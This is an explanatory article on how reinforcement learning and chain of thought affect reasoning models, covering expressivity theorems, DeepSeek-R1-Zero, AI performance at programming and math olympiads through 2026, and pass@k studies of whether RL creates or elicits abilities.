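The calculations above ignore the length of an attempt, which also matters. Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed number of layers. A transformer passes information through each layer once to choose the next token. Each layer can do many calculations at the same time, but the number of consecutive operations for each token doesn't grow with the difficulty of the problem.

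A ball starts under one of five cups, and a list describes 1,000 shuffles of the cups. You can find the ball by following it through the shuffles one at a time, which takes 1,000 steps. It is faster to combine all the neighboring pairs of shuffles at the same time, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one shuffle is left. This takes about 10 rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, while a model's number of layers is fixed.

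A chain of thought gets around this. After each shuffle, the model can write down where the ball is. That token becomes part of the input, so the last layer's result goes back in at the first layer. For each new token, the model makes another full pass through its layers, starting from everything it has written so far.

Two groups of researchers turned this intuition into theorems, using computer science's standard classes of problem difficulty. Let n be the length of the input, and call a quantity polynomial if it grows no faster than some power of n. AC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers and a polynomial number of AND, OR and NOT gates. TC⁰ also allows gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of n, and P contains those it can solve in polynomial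 time. P/poly, a slightly larger class than P, contains the problems that circuits with a polynomial number of gates can solve. Regular languages, which include the puzzle with the cups, are patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize in a single reading.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) give the following limits. The first limit listed for Merrill and Sabharwal comes from earlier work.

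| Tokens written before the answer | Merrill and Sabharwal | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None | No more than TC⁰ | No more than AC⁰ or TC⁰, depending on precision |
| Proportional to log n | No more than L | Still no more than AC⁰ or TC⁰ |
| Proportional to n | At least all regular languages | At least all regular languages |
| Any power of n | Exactly P | Exactly P/poly |

Li and colleagues prove the positive results by showing how a transformer can simulate a circuit, which is a list of gates that each take their inputs from earlier gates. The transformer writes the value of one gate per token, looking up that gate's two inputs among the tokens already written. So T tokens are enough to compute anything that a circuit with T gates can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal use one token for each step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer.

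A very short chain adds little. If the model writes only about log n tokens, the number of possible chains is at most a power of n. A circuit can check them all in parallel and keep the consistent one, so it needs no extra layers to reproduce the result.

The theorems rest on different assumptions. Merrill and Sabharwal let the numerical precision grow with the logarithm of the length of the text. Their positive results also require a small change to how the network rescales its internal values and an idealized form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier tokens. In this form, each attention unit spreads its weight evenly over the positions it selects and excludes the current token. The upper limits on what transformers can do hold with or without these changes.

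Li and colleagues keep the number of layers fixed and round the result after every operation, as real computers do. Their limit is AC⁰ if the precision is constant, and TC⁰ if the precision grows with log n and the network uses fixed-point numbers. They also allow a different network for each input length, so they get P/poly rather than P.

Some of the claimed gains depend on conjectures. Most specialists expect that TC⁰ is too weak for the cup puzzle, but nobody has proved it. The result for constant precision is firmer because it rests on a proof that no AC⁰ circuit can determine whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Under Li and colleagues' assumptions, a transformer that answers immediately therefore can't do this once the string is long enough, while one that writes down, as it goes, whether the count so far is odd or even can. *On the Expressive Power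 of Transformers* (2026), a survey, still places essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought inside TC⁰.

However, these limits concern inputs of unlimited length. A network with many layers may handle every case that comes up in practice, and Li and colleagues found that even a single layer could learn to tell odd counts from even ones at the lengths they tried. The positive results also show only that some setting of the connections would work, not that training will find it.

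Li and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on tasks that included a version of the cups puzzle, in which the network had to combine a sequence of permutations of five objects. Without a chain of thought, its accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing. With a chain of thought, it solved the task well unless it had only a few layers.

Serial computation is the best explanation for why the written steps helped, at least for tasks of this kind. The steps also gave the network more information during training, but that information alone wasn't enough. When the researchers trained other networks to output the same intermediate results without feeding them back in as input, those networks still did badly on the permutation task.

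Full-sized models show a rough parallel. On 366 problems from mathematics competitions held in 2024, DeepSeek-R1, a successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of working. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, solved 24.7% with an average of 711 tokens. Taking a majority vote over 16 of GPT-4o's attempts used more tokens in total than DeepSeek-R1 did but hardly improved the score. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the attempts being independent, so that none could build on another. The two models differ in many other ways, though, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

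### What human text leaves out

These theorems don't require reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues' small networks learned to write their intermediate steps by imitating examples, and a base model can write out its working too. But people publish little of their own working, so there are few examples to imitate.

A mathematician may spend a week on a proof, follow several ideas that lead nowhere, and then publish two pages that contain none of them. A base model predicting those pages has to produce the first line of the proof directly from the statement of the theorem, without the week's thought. It will do this badly, and the training text gives it no example of the intermediate work. If it predicted that work before the proof, its loss would go up, because the work isn't on the page. Yudkowsky's point about limited computing steps applies especially strongly here.

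Some of the text used in pretraining does show reasoning. Textbooks contain worked examples, and people on web forums argue, make mistakes and correct each other. Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on a significant volume of written reasoning in mathematical and programming text. They also observe that the solutions people write for models to imitate often leave out the steps where the writer reflects or checks a result.

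An outcome reward doesn't need published examples of such working. If the model is correct more often when it stops to check a sum than when it carries on, training makes checking more common. The reward also doesn't penalize extra tokens within the maximum length. It can therefore teach a model to use the serial computation that a chain of thought allows, but the model must first produce some useful working by chance.

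### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek gave DeepSeek-R1-Zero no human examples of how to reason. Companies usually train a base model to imitate written solutions before starting reinforcement learning, but Guo and colleagues skipped this stage because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They gave the model problems, an instruction to think before answering, and rewards.

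Its average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts, it reached 86.7%. Human contestants averaged 37.8%. Reworded questions from that exam may have been in the base model's training text, since DeepSeek's filter looked only for exact matches of ten-token sequences. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% on the 2025 exam, held after its training, so leaked questions can't explain most of the result.

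The model's responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. Guo and colleagues say the model learned this naturally. That is fair for most of the run, but the cap on response length had been restricting part of the growth. Length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, when the researchers raised the cap from 32,768 tokens to 65,536.

The model's written reasoning also changed. The researchers counted words that suggest reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found five to seven times as many at the end of training as at the start. "Wait" hardly appeared early in training, came up occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. In one attempt at an equation, the model stopped partway, wrote that it was having an "aha moment", and went back over its steps.

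The model probably did not invent self-checking. The word counts were totals, so longer responses would have raised them even if the model reflected no more often per page. The model also used most of the listed words before training had changed it much, which suggests that the base model already knew how to write this way. Its training text included reasoning by people, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could have picked up the habit from people, other models, or both.

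DeepSeek tested part of this worry with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model. It was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, so it could not have copied o1's reasoning. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, while the version its developers had trained to follow instructions scored 7.9%. So reinforcement learning can produce large gains without any text from an earlier reasoning model. But the model may still have learned to check its work from human text, and we can't tell from the score alone how it improved. The result also suggests that size was not the only reason for DeepSeek's early failures, since this model had 7 billion parameters too.

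Most likely, the base model could already check its work but rarely did, and reinforcement learning made it do so often and taught it when checking helps. This would fit the exploration problem, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen a behavior that the model never produces.

Guo and colleagues' suspicion about human patterns of reasoning has less support. They began training DeepSeek-R1 on thousands of chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1-Zero that people and another model had rewritten in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME (79.8% against 77.9%) but lower on China's national high school olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%). It also had further training on writing and general questions, so the difference in style may have had little to do with either result.

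## How do reasoning models compare with the best human contestants?

Reasoning models have outscored the best human contestants in several programming contests, and two companies claim perfect scores at the leading mathematics contest for school students. The models outscored the typical contestant about a year before they first beat the best one. But the best-documented winning system wrote more than a thousand programs for each problem. Most developers also reveal too little about their training for readers to tell how much reinforcement learning contributed.

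### Programming contests up to 2024

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares the company's models on Codeforces, a website that holds programming contests and rates the contestants. The researchers simulated contests held after the models' training data ended, with the usual limits on each program's running time and memory.

| System | Main change | Rating | Percentile of competitors |
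|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Not a reasoning model | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | Early reasoning model | 1,258 | 62nd |
| o1 | More training | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi | More reinforcement learning on programming | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with a filter | Rejects programs that fail the published tests | 2,092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi with full selection method | Also groups and ranks programs | 2,214 | 98th |
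| o3 | Much more reinforcement learning, no hand-built selection | 2,724 | 99.8th |

The percentiles compare the models with people who enter programming contests. Most people who wrote the code in the training text don't enter such contests and would probably do much worse. So o1-preview was very likely better at these problems than most of the people who wrote its training text, although more than a third of competitors beat it.

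The cleanest comparison is between o1 and o1-ioi, which OpenAI made by continuing o1's reinforcement learning with a focus on hard programming problems. This extra training raised the rating by 134 points, and a hand-built method for choosing among many attempts added another 407.

OpenAI designed o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The system competed under the same rules as the students, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. Each problem has several subtasks that earn partial credit. For each subtask, the system wrote 10,000 programs, ran them on test inputs it had generated, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, and ranked the groups. It scored 213 out of 600 points, which placed it in the 49th percentile.

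Submitting 50 programs at random would have scored 156 on average, so the selection method added almost 60 points. The system could already write gold-medal solutions but often failed to select them. With a limit of 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, it would have scored 362, just above the gold medal threshold of about 360.

OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3 without the hand-built method. The researchers sampled 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation, which earned a score of 396. When a solution was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second, slow but simple program and checked whether the two gave the same outputs. According to OpenAI, this behavior emerged from reinforcement learning and helped make the hand-built method unnecessary.

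That description of the two systems is fair, but the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. The version of o3 tested on the IOI was also trained on newer data, and the paper doesn't report how much reinforcement learning either model received.

### Gold medals and a first win in 2025

At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), school students write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six and scored 35 points, the lowest score that earned a gold medal. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the olympiad's coordinators marked Gemini's proofs by the same criteria as the students'. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's model had no internet access or other tools, and three former medalists marked its work.

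Both systems failed on the sixth problem, which is meant to be the hardest. The software developer Simon Willison notes that only six of the 630 contestants got full marks on it. The models therefore did better than most of a very strong field, but a few teenagers solved a problem that neither model could.

Human judges also had to grade the proofs. The two gold medals are strong evidence that reasoning models are good at more than problems with short answers. One might have doubted this because DeepSeek had trained without proofs, having no reliable way to check them.

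At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* reports that the system had the same five-hour time limit as the contestants and the same limit of 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI combined several general-purpose models rather than training a special one this time. The strongest of them had just won gold in mathematics.

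A human still won the 2025 heuristic final of the AtCoder World Tour, which features some of the world's best competitive programmers. Contestants in the heuristic division look for the best approximate solution to an open-ended problem. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model led for most of the ten hours before the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, narrowly beat it. The model finished ahead of the other 11 people. OpenAI's models weren't yet good enough to compete in AtCoder's algorithm division, where problems have exact solutions.

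An AI system first beat every human entrant in one of these major finals in September 2025, at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). University teams had five hours to solve 12 problems, and a program earned credit only if it passed every test. OpenAI's system solved all 12, while the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. The system combined GPT-5 with an experimental reasoning model, which selected which programs to submit to an official judge. GPT-5 solved 11 of the problems, and the experimental model solved the last one on the ninth submission.

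Google's Gemini solved 10 problems, which would have put it second among the 139 teams. It finished one of them, about filling reservoirs through a network of ducts, within half an hour, and no human team solved it. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, explain that several Gemini agents each proposed solutions, ran them on tests, and improved them using all the agents' attempts. The contest's organizers confirmed that the solutions were correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

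### Wins over the best humans in 2026

An agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI beat 804 human entrants to win a four-hour AtCoder heuristic contest, Aliyeva reported in January 2026 (*AI defeats all programmers at international tournament*). The agent used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and taking part cost about $1,300.

OpenAI's system faced a stronger field at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in July. The organizers chose a heuristic problem they thought would suit humans, but the system still won easily. Psyho told Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match its score, though he stressed that this was hard to estimate.

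In the algorithm division, the system solved all five problems in seven hours and scored 8,300 points. The best of the 12 human finalists scored 4,300, and none of them solved the third or fifth problem. The system had no internet access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*, but OpenAI sponsored the event. The system was stuck on two of the problems for hours, and one of them took it about three hours to solve. Psyho observed that earlier systems either solved a problem quickly or could not solve it. If he is right, the newer system makes better use of long periods of work.

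Digital Journal's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest* (2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, each said their model had scored 100% at the 2026 IMO. These claims are weaker evidence than Gemini's 2025 score unless the olympiad's coordinators marked the proofs, as they did for Gemini. A perfect score also can't show that a model is better than the best contestants, since people can get one too.

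The IOI allows a clearer comparison, because the top contestant in 2026 scored well below the maximum. Zhong's *IOI 2026* lists 375 contestants from 92 countries and territories. The winner scored 498.27 out of 600, and the gold medal threshold was 361.12. A system built by the chip company Nvidia scored 535.4. It worked on the problems during the contest, before they became public, so it can't have seen them in training. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) say in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that they kept to the contestants' limits on time, submissions and internet access. The score is unofficial, because the organizers didn't supervise the run.

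### How much depends on repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time. If it writes 1,000 programs, at least one is almost certain to be correct, but the IOI accepts only 50 submissions. If the system chooses 50 at random, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Researchers call the probability of at least one success in k attempts pass@k, so here pass@50 is about 40% and pass@1,000 is nearly 100%. A good way of choosing submissions can bring a system's result closer to pass@1,000 than to pass@50.

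Nvidia's standard method takes up to five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the system submits 10 that differ as much as possible. The contest returns a score for every subtask. The system gives the model these scores and three of the earlier programs before it writes the next batch.

Ficek and colleagues measured the effect on the 2025 IOI problems, where the gold threshold was 438.3 points. They tested a small model, Nano-CC, and a much larger one, Ultra-CC:

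| Model | One attempt per problem | Best results from 200 attempts | Five rounds, 50 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano-CC | 291 | 461 | 468 |
| Ultra-CC | 304 | 505 | 502 |

With one attempt per problem, neither model comes near a gold medal. Repeated attempts add about 180 points to the small model's score and 200 to the large one's. The difference between the models also becomes clearer, as the large model's lead grows from 13 points to 34.

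The system that outscored the best human in 2026 used a version of Ultra-CC that Nvidia had compressed to run 3.7 times as fast. Compression reduced the model's single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 356 points to 317, but the researchers accepted the loss because the extra speed let them sample more programs. In the last round, they generated 1,000 candidates per problem instead of 200, ran them on test inputs that the model had helped create, and submitted the 10 that ranked highest.

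The system could write up to 1,800 programs per problem, or 10,800 for the whole contest. On the 2025 problems, the uncompressed model used about 84,000 tokens per attempt. If the attempts in 2026 were about as long, the system produced around 900 million tokens, which would take a person years to read. It ran on up to 760 Nvidia processors. Ficek and colleagues therefore describe the result as a comparison of systems under the same time and submission limits, but not with equal resources.

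The result was not just luck. After the contest, the researchers ran the standard method five times on the same problems and averaged 521.7 points. The worst run scored 495.0, slightly below the human winner's score.

Large-scale sampling can also make up for a weaker model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reached the gold threshold at the 2025 IOI with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. The method generated many programs, grouped them by behavior, ranked the groups and submitted from them in turn. In later tests by Ficek and colleagues, the same model averaged only 244 points with one attempt per problem.

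Human contestants can also make 50 submissions and learn from the scores, so limiting a model to one attempt would give it a harder task than theirs. Contestants also try and reject ideas before submitting anything. The extra attempts are therefore not a good reason to dismiss these results. The large difference is that the system can do much more work in the same number of hours.

The results are therefore stronger evidence about the whole system than about the model alone. A program that samples many answers and selects among them can outscore every human even if the model would usually lose to many of them on a single attempt. OpenAI's systems may depend less on sampling and selection, but its accounts don't establish whether they do. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI researcher described the 2026 AtCoder system as a model with a small program around it to scale up computation, but the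 article gives no score for the model alone.

### How much credit reinforcement learning deserves

Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, credited the company's 2025 mathematics result to "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling" in a post that Willison quotes. Lin and Cheng list more factors for Gemini, including pretraining, reinforcement learning and parallel thinking, but don't say how much each contributed. These people know how their companies trained the systems, but outsiders can't check the claims without the training data, the amount of compute used, or a version of the model trained without reinforcement learning. Samadi and colleagues complain that developers often claim gold medals without disclosing their methods.

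Nvidia disclosed much more, and most of its model's improvement came from imitation. Before its special training, the small model scored 130 points on the 2025 IOI with one attempt per problem. It then learned to imitate 1.2 million pieces of written reasoning from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger model, and its score rose to 280. Reinforcement learning raised the score by only another 11 points, to 291. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage, 30 steps of reinforcement learning raised the score from 130 to about 149.

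This doesn't show that reinforcement learning is generally weak. Ficek and colleagues had only 2,847 training problems and chose the model from step 39, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. An attempt could run to 255,000 tokens but received only one reward, 1 or 0, at the end, so it was hard to tell which parts had helped. And after so much imitation, the model may already have made the easiest improvements.

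Nvidia didn't use reinforcement learning to train the larger model on programming in this project, because it would have cost too much. Instead, it trained the model for the 2026 contest to imitate the reasoning of GLM-5.2, another developer's model. Imitation was the final training stage before the clearest win over a human champion. But Nvidia had started from a version of the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so the result can't be credited to imitation alone.

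DeepSeek-R1-Zero is still the best public evidence for reinforcement learning, because it shows that this training can take a base model past ordinary contestants. Reinforcement learning probably also contributed a great deal to the wins over the best contestants, since every developer that describes its training in any detail used it somewhere, but nobody has published an experiment that measures the size of that contribution.

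### From contest problems to open problems

Contests suit reasoning models unusually well. Every problem already has a known solution, and a good contestant can solve one in a few hours. Programming contests also score solutions with test suites, the same kind of check that supplies the reward during training.

Gains on longer programming tasks look smaller. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* includes 65 tasks that resemble real software projects, with code spread over several files. o1-preview improved on GPT-4o's first-attempt success rate by about 10%, and o1 added another 3%, reaching 63.9%. On Codeforces, GPT-4o was in the 11th percentile and o1 in the 89th. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and these models are old, but a rise in contest rating probably exaggerates how much a model has improved at a programmer's ordinary work.

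Open problems in mathematics are a harder test, because solving a well-known one means succeeding where every mathematician who tried it has failed. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which claim full or partial solutions to problems that fall into 372 groups. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a major open question in theoretical computer science, and a solution to a problem in operator algebras that dates from the 1940s. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

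If each group answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about 9% of the problems it tried. That rate would be remarkable if specialists had tried and failed to solve these problems, but some open problems have received years of attention and others hardly any. No one has measured how many of the 4,000 a team of mathematicians could solve with a similar effort. OpenAI also hasn't published its prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received.

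OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. One day of corrections is too little to judge how many errors remain, even though three is a small fraction of 722. An OpenAI representative said the company had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

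Many of the manuscripts come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step of a proof. This is much better evidence than a convincing text, though someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians wanted to solve. The same applies to OpenAI's claim in September to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. OpenAI said its model took 88 hours to produce the solution, and formalization and verification took another 17.

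An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings in the October manuscripts. But if even one of the formally checked proofs holds up as a new result, it would show that a reasoning model can prove something that nobody who wrote its training text had proved. Showing that these models are better research mathematicians than people would require a much broader comparison.

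## Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring out existing ones?

On standard mathematics and programming tests, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at problems its base model could already solve occasionally. In controlled experiments, it has also taught models to combine skills they had only used separately. Nobody knows how much each effect contributes to the largest systems. Even if reinforcement learning only made rare successes reliable, it could still take a model past human level, because those successes aren't necessarily limited to what people can do.

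### What pass@k measures

Most of the dispute rests on pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. This is the ordinary success rate when k = 1, but at k = 256 it is closer to measuring whether the model can solve the problem at all.

One could estimate pass@k by sampling k attempts and looking for a correct one, but the result would depend heavily on luck. Researchers usually sample a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

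pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose a model gets 2 of 10 attempts right. There are 252 ways to choose 5 of the 10, and 56 of them miss both correct attempts, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. It is tempting to take the success rate of 20% and calculate 1 − 0.8⁵ instead, which gives 67%, but this shortcut is too low on average. The formula is unbiased because each set of k attempts is itself a fair sample of k attempts.

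One model can score higher than another when each gets a few attempts per problem (small k) but lower when each gets many (large k). Suppose that on half of a test's problems, the base model succeeds 10% of the time and the trained model 90%. On the other half, the base model succeeds 1% of the time and the trained model never does. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 5.5%. The base model overtakes it at 18 attempts. At 256 attempts, the base model scores about 96%, while the trained model cannot exceed 50%.

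Training can make a model fail at problems it could previously solve, because it uses the same network for every problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, a 2026 paper, points out that success on some problems makes the model's attempts less varied, so it can stop trying a rare approach that would have solved a harder problem.

### Base models that catch up

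Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, report crossing curves like these in real models. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. The base models were Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems to the AIME, with k up to 128 on some and 1,024 on others.

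The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them, usually once the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. Two models with especially strong AIME results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started out nearly 30% ahead of their base models, but the base models eventually overtook them too. The researchers found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures, although most of the starting models there had already learned to follow instructions.

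On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. From a list of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model had also solved all but one of those.

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

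| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became more reliable but solved fewer problems overall. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems and only 3 points on the new ones. Each step used 128 problems, so by the end the model had gone through the training set almost 29 times. Some of the drop in problems solved may therefore come from repeatedly training on a small set of problems, which larger training runs could avoid.

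The researchers also compared six training algorithms, including GRPO and Proximal Policy Optimization. None changed pass@256 by much more than two points. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model, with 96.4% to 97.4% against 96.2%. The paper's claim that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at large k is therefore too strong. Its results better support the weaker claim that training hardly changed what the models could solve in 256 attempts, and reduced it in the longest run.

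The curves are also least certain at their far ends, where k equals the number of attempts sampled, so the formula gives each problem either 0 or 1. On a test with 30 problems, one lucky attempt can add more than 3 percentage points.

None of the six algorithms came close to using everything the base model could do. The trained models solved between 24% and 28% of the new problems on the first attempt, while the base model solved 69% within 256 attempts. With a small enough KL penalty, the ideal model in Korbak and colleagues' formula would solve nearly all of that 69% on its first attempt.

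Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's outputs, did extend the boundary. DeepSeek had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1, and the resulting model's score stayed well above the base model's as k increased. It is less surprising that imitation taught a model to solve new problems when reinforcement learning didn't, given that the teacher was a much larger model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning.

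### Lucky guesses

Pass@k counts any attempt with the right final answer, including a guess. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts, so on average pass@k would count about 19 of the 30 problems as solved.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection by reading the solutions to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the grade-school benchmark, the base model solved 25 problems with a success rate below 5%, and 24 of them had at least one solution with correct reasoning. The trained model also had 25 such problems, and 23 of them met the same standard. For the AIME, the researchers first removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without any working. The base model still overtook the trained one on the remaining 18. It solved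 seven of the hardest, and five of the six that the researchers could judge clearly had a solution with correct reasoning.

These checks rule out that the base model was only guessing, but they may have been lenient. In one of the two solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct, the model has to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. It adds up the owners of each item and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and twice 234 and gets 805 instead of 905. The mistakes cancel, and it reaches the right answer, 73. The method is sound, so this isn't a lucky guess, but a strict marker wouldn't call the reasoning correct.

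Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which requires at least one attempt with both a correct answer and a correct chain of thought. They applied it to DAPO-32B and its base model, using a smaller reasoning model to judge each chain several times. By this measure, DAPO-32B stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The gap was clearest on the 2025 exam, which took place after the base model's training data ended. The difference was small on two easier benchmarks, and DAPO-32B did not improve on the base model on Minerva.

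Rewarding only the answer can also improve the reasoning, because correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Suppose that 10% of a model's attempts contain correct reasoning, that correct reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, and that flawed reasoning does so 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.27, and its standard deviation is 0.44. Attempts with correct reasoning then have an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.27) / 0.44, or about +1.4, and flawed ones have (0.2 − 0.27) / 0.44, or about −0.2, so on average training makes correct reasoning more likely.

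This holds only if correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Even then, flawed reasoning can persist. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model eventually answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, but many of those answers still came with flawed reasoning.

The new measure probably removes some false successes, but it may also favor the trained model. It counts incomplete reasoning as wrong, so a base model that finds a valid solution but skips steps gets no credit. The judge is also a reasoning model, and it could give higher scores to chains of thought that resemble its own. Yue and colleagues also saw the curves cross in programming, where guessing can't explain the results because a program has to pass a set of tests. But the evidence from programming is mixed, because Wen and colleagues cite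 another team whose trained model kept its lead on a programming benchmark.

### Longer training

Another reply comes from Mingjie Liu and colleagues, who suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within a single subject and stopped before the model had really begun to explore. Their 2025 project, ProRL, continued reinforcement learning for much longer than usual. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team found new reasoning patterns after training but acknowledged that some pass@k results got worse.

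The table above doesn't necessarily contradict this, even though coverage fell as training went on, because that run used a small set of mathematics problems over and over. More steps on varied problems could easily have the opposite effect. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger training runs would eventually pass the base model. Their run had less than a twentieth as many steps as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's.

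### Skills that a model has to combine

Outsiders rarely know what a large model's training text contained. If the model solves a new kind of problem after reinforcement learning, it may already have learned the solution from that text. Some researchers avoid this uncertainty by inventing tasks that no base model could have seen.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model to predict the output of string functions with meaningless names such as func_16. The model learned each function separately, with its definition in view. The researchers then hid the definitions and asked the model to predict the output of combined functions. For example, if func_16 reverses a string and func_2 repeats it a given number of times, applying func_16 to "abc" and then func_2 with the number 3 gives "cbacbacba".

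Yuan and colleagues explain in a blog post that a model learned to combine functions when reinforcement learning trained it on combinations, but not when it trained it on single functions. The model trained on combinations also solved deeper combinations than any in its training. The skill carried over to another task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations.

A blog summary with the same title, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), reports that on single functions, and to a lesser extent on pairs, the untrained model's pass@k caught up with the trained model's as k grew, much as in Yue and colleagues' tests. With three or more functions, the trained model kept a large lead even at high k.

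When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate its own correct answers, it didn't learn to handle deeper combinations. This is surprising, since reinforcement learning is so similar to imitating one's own successes. Reinforcement learning also pushes the model away from its failures, but the experiment doesn't establish that this explains the different result.

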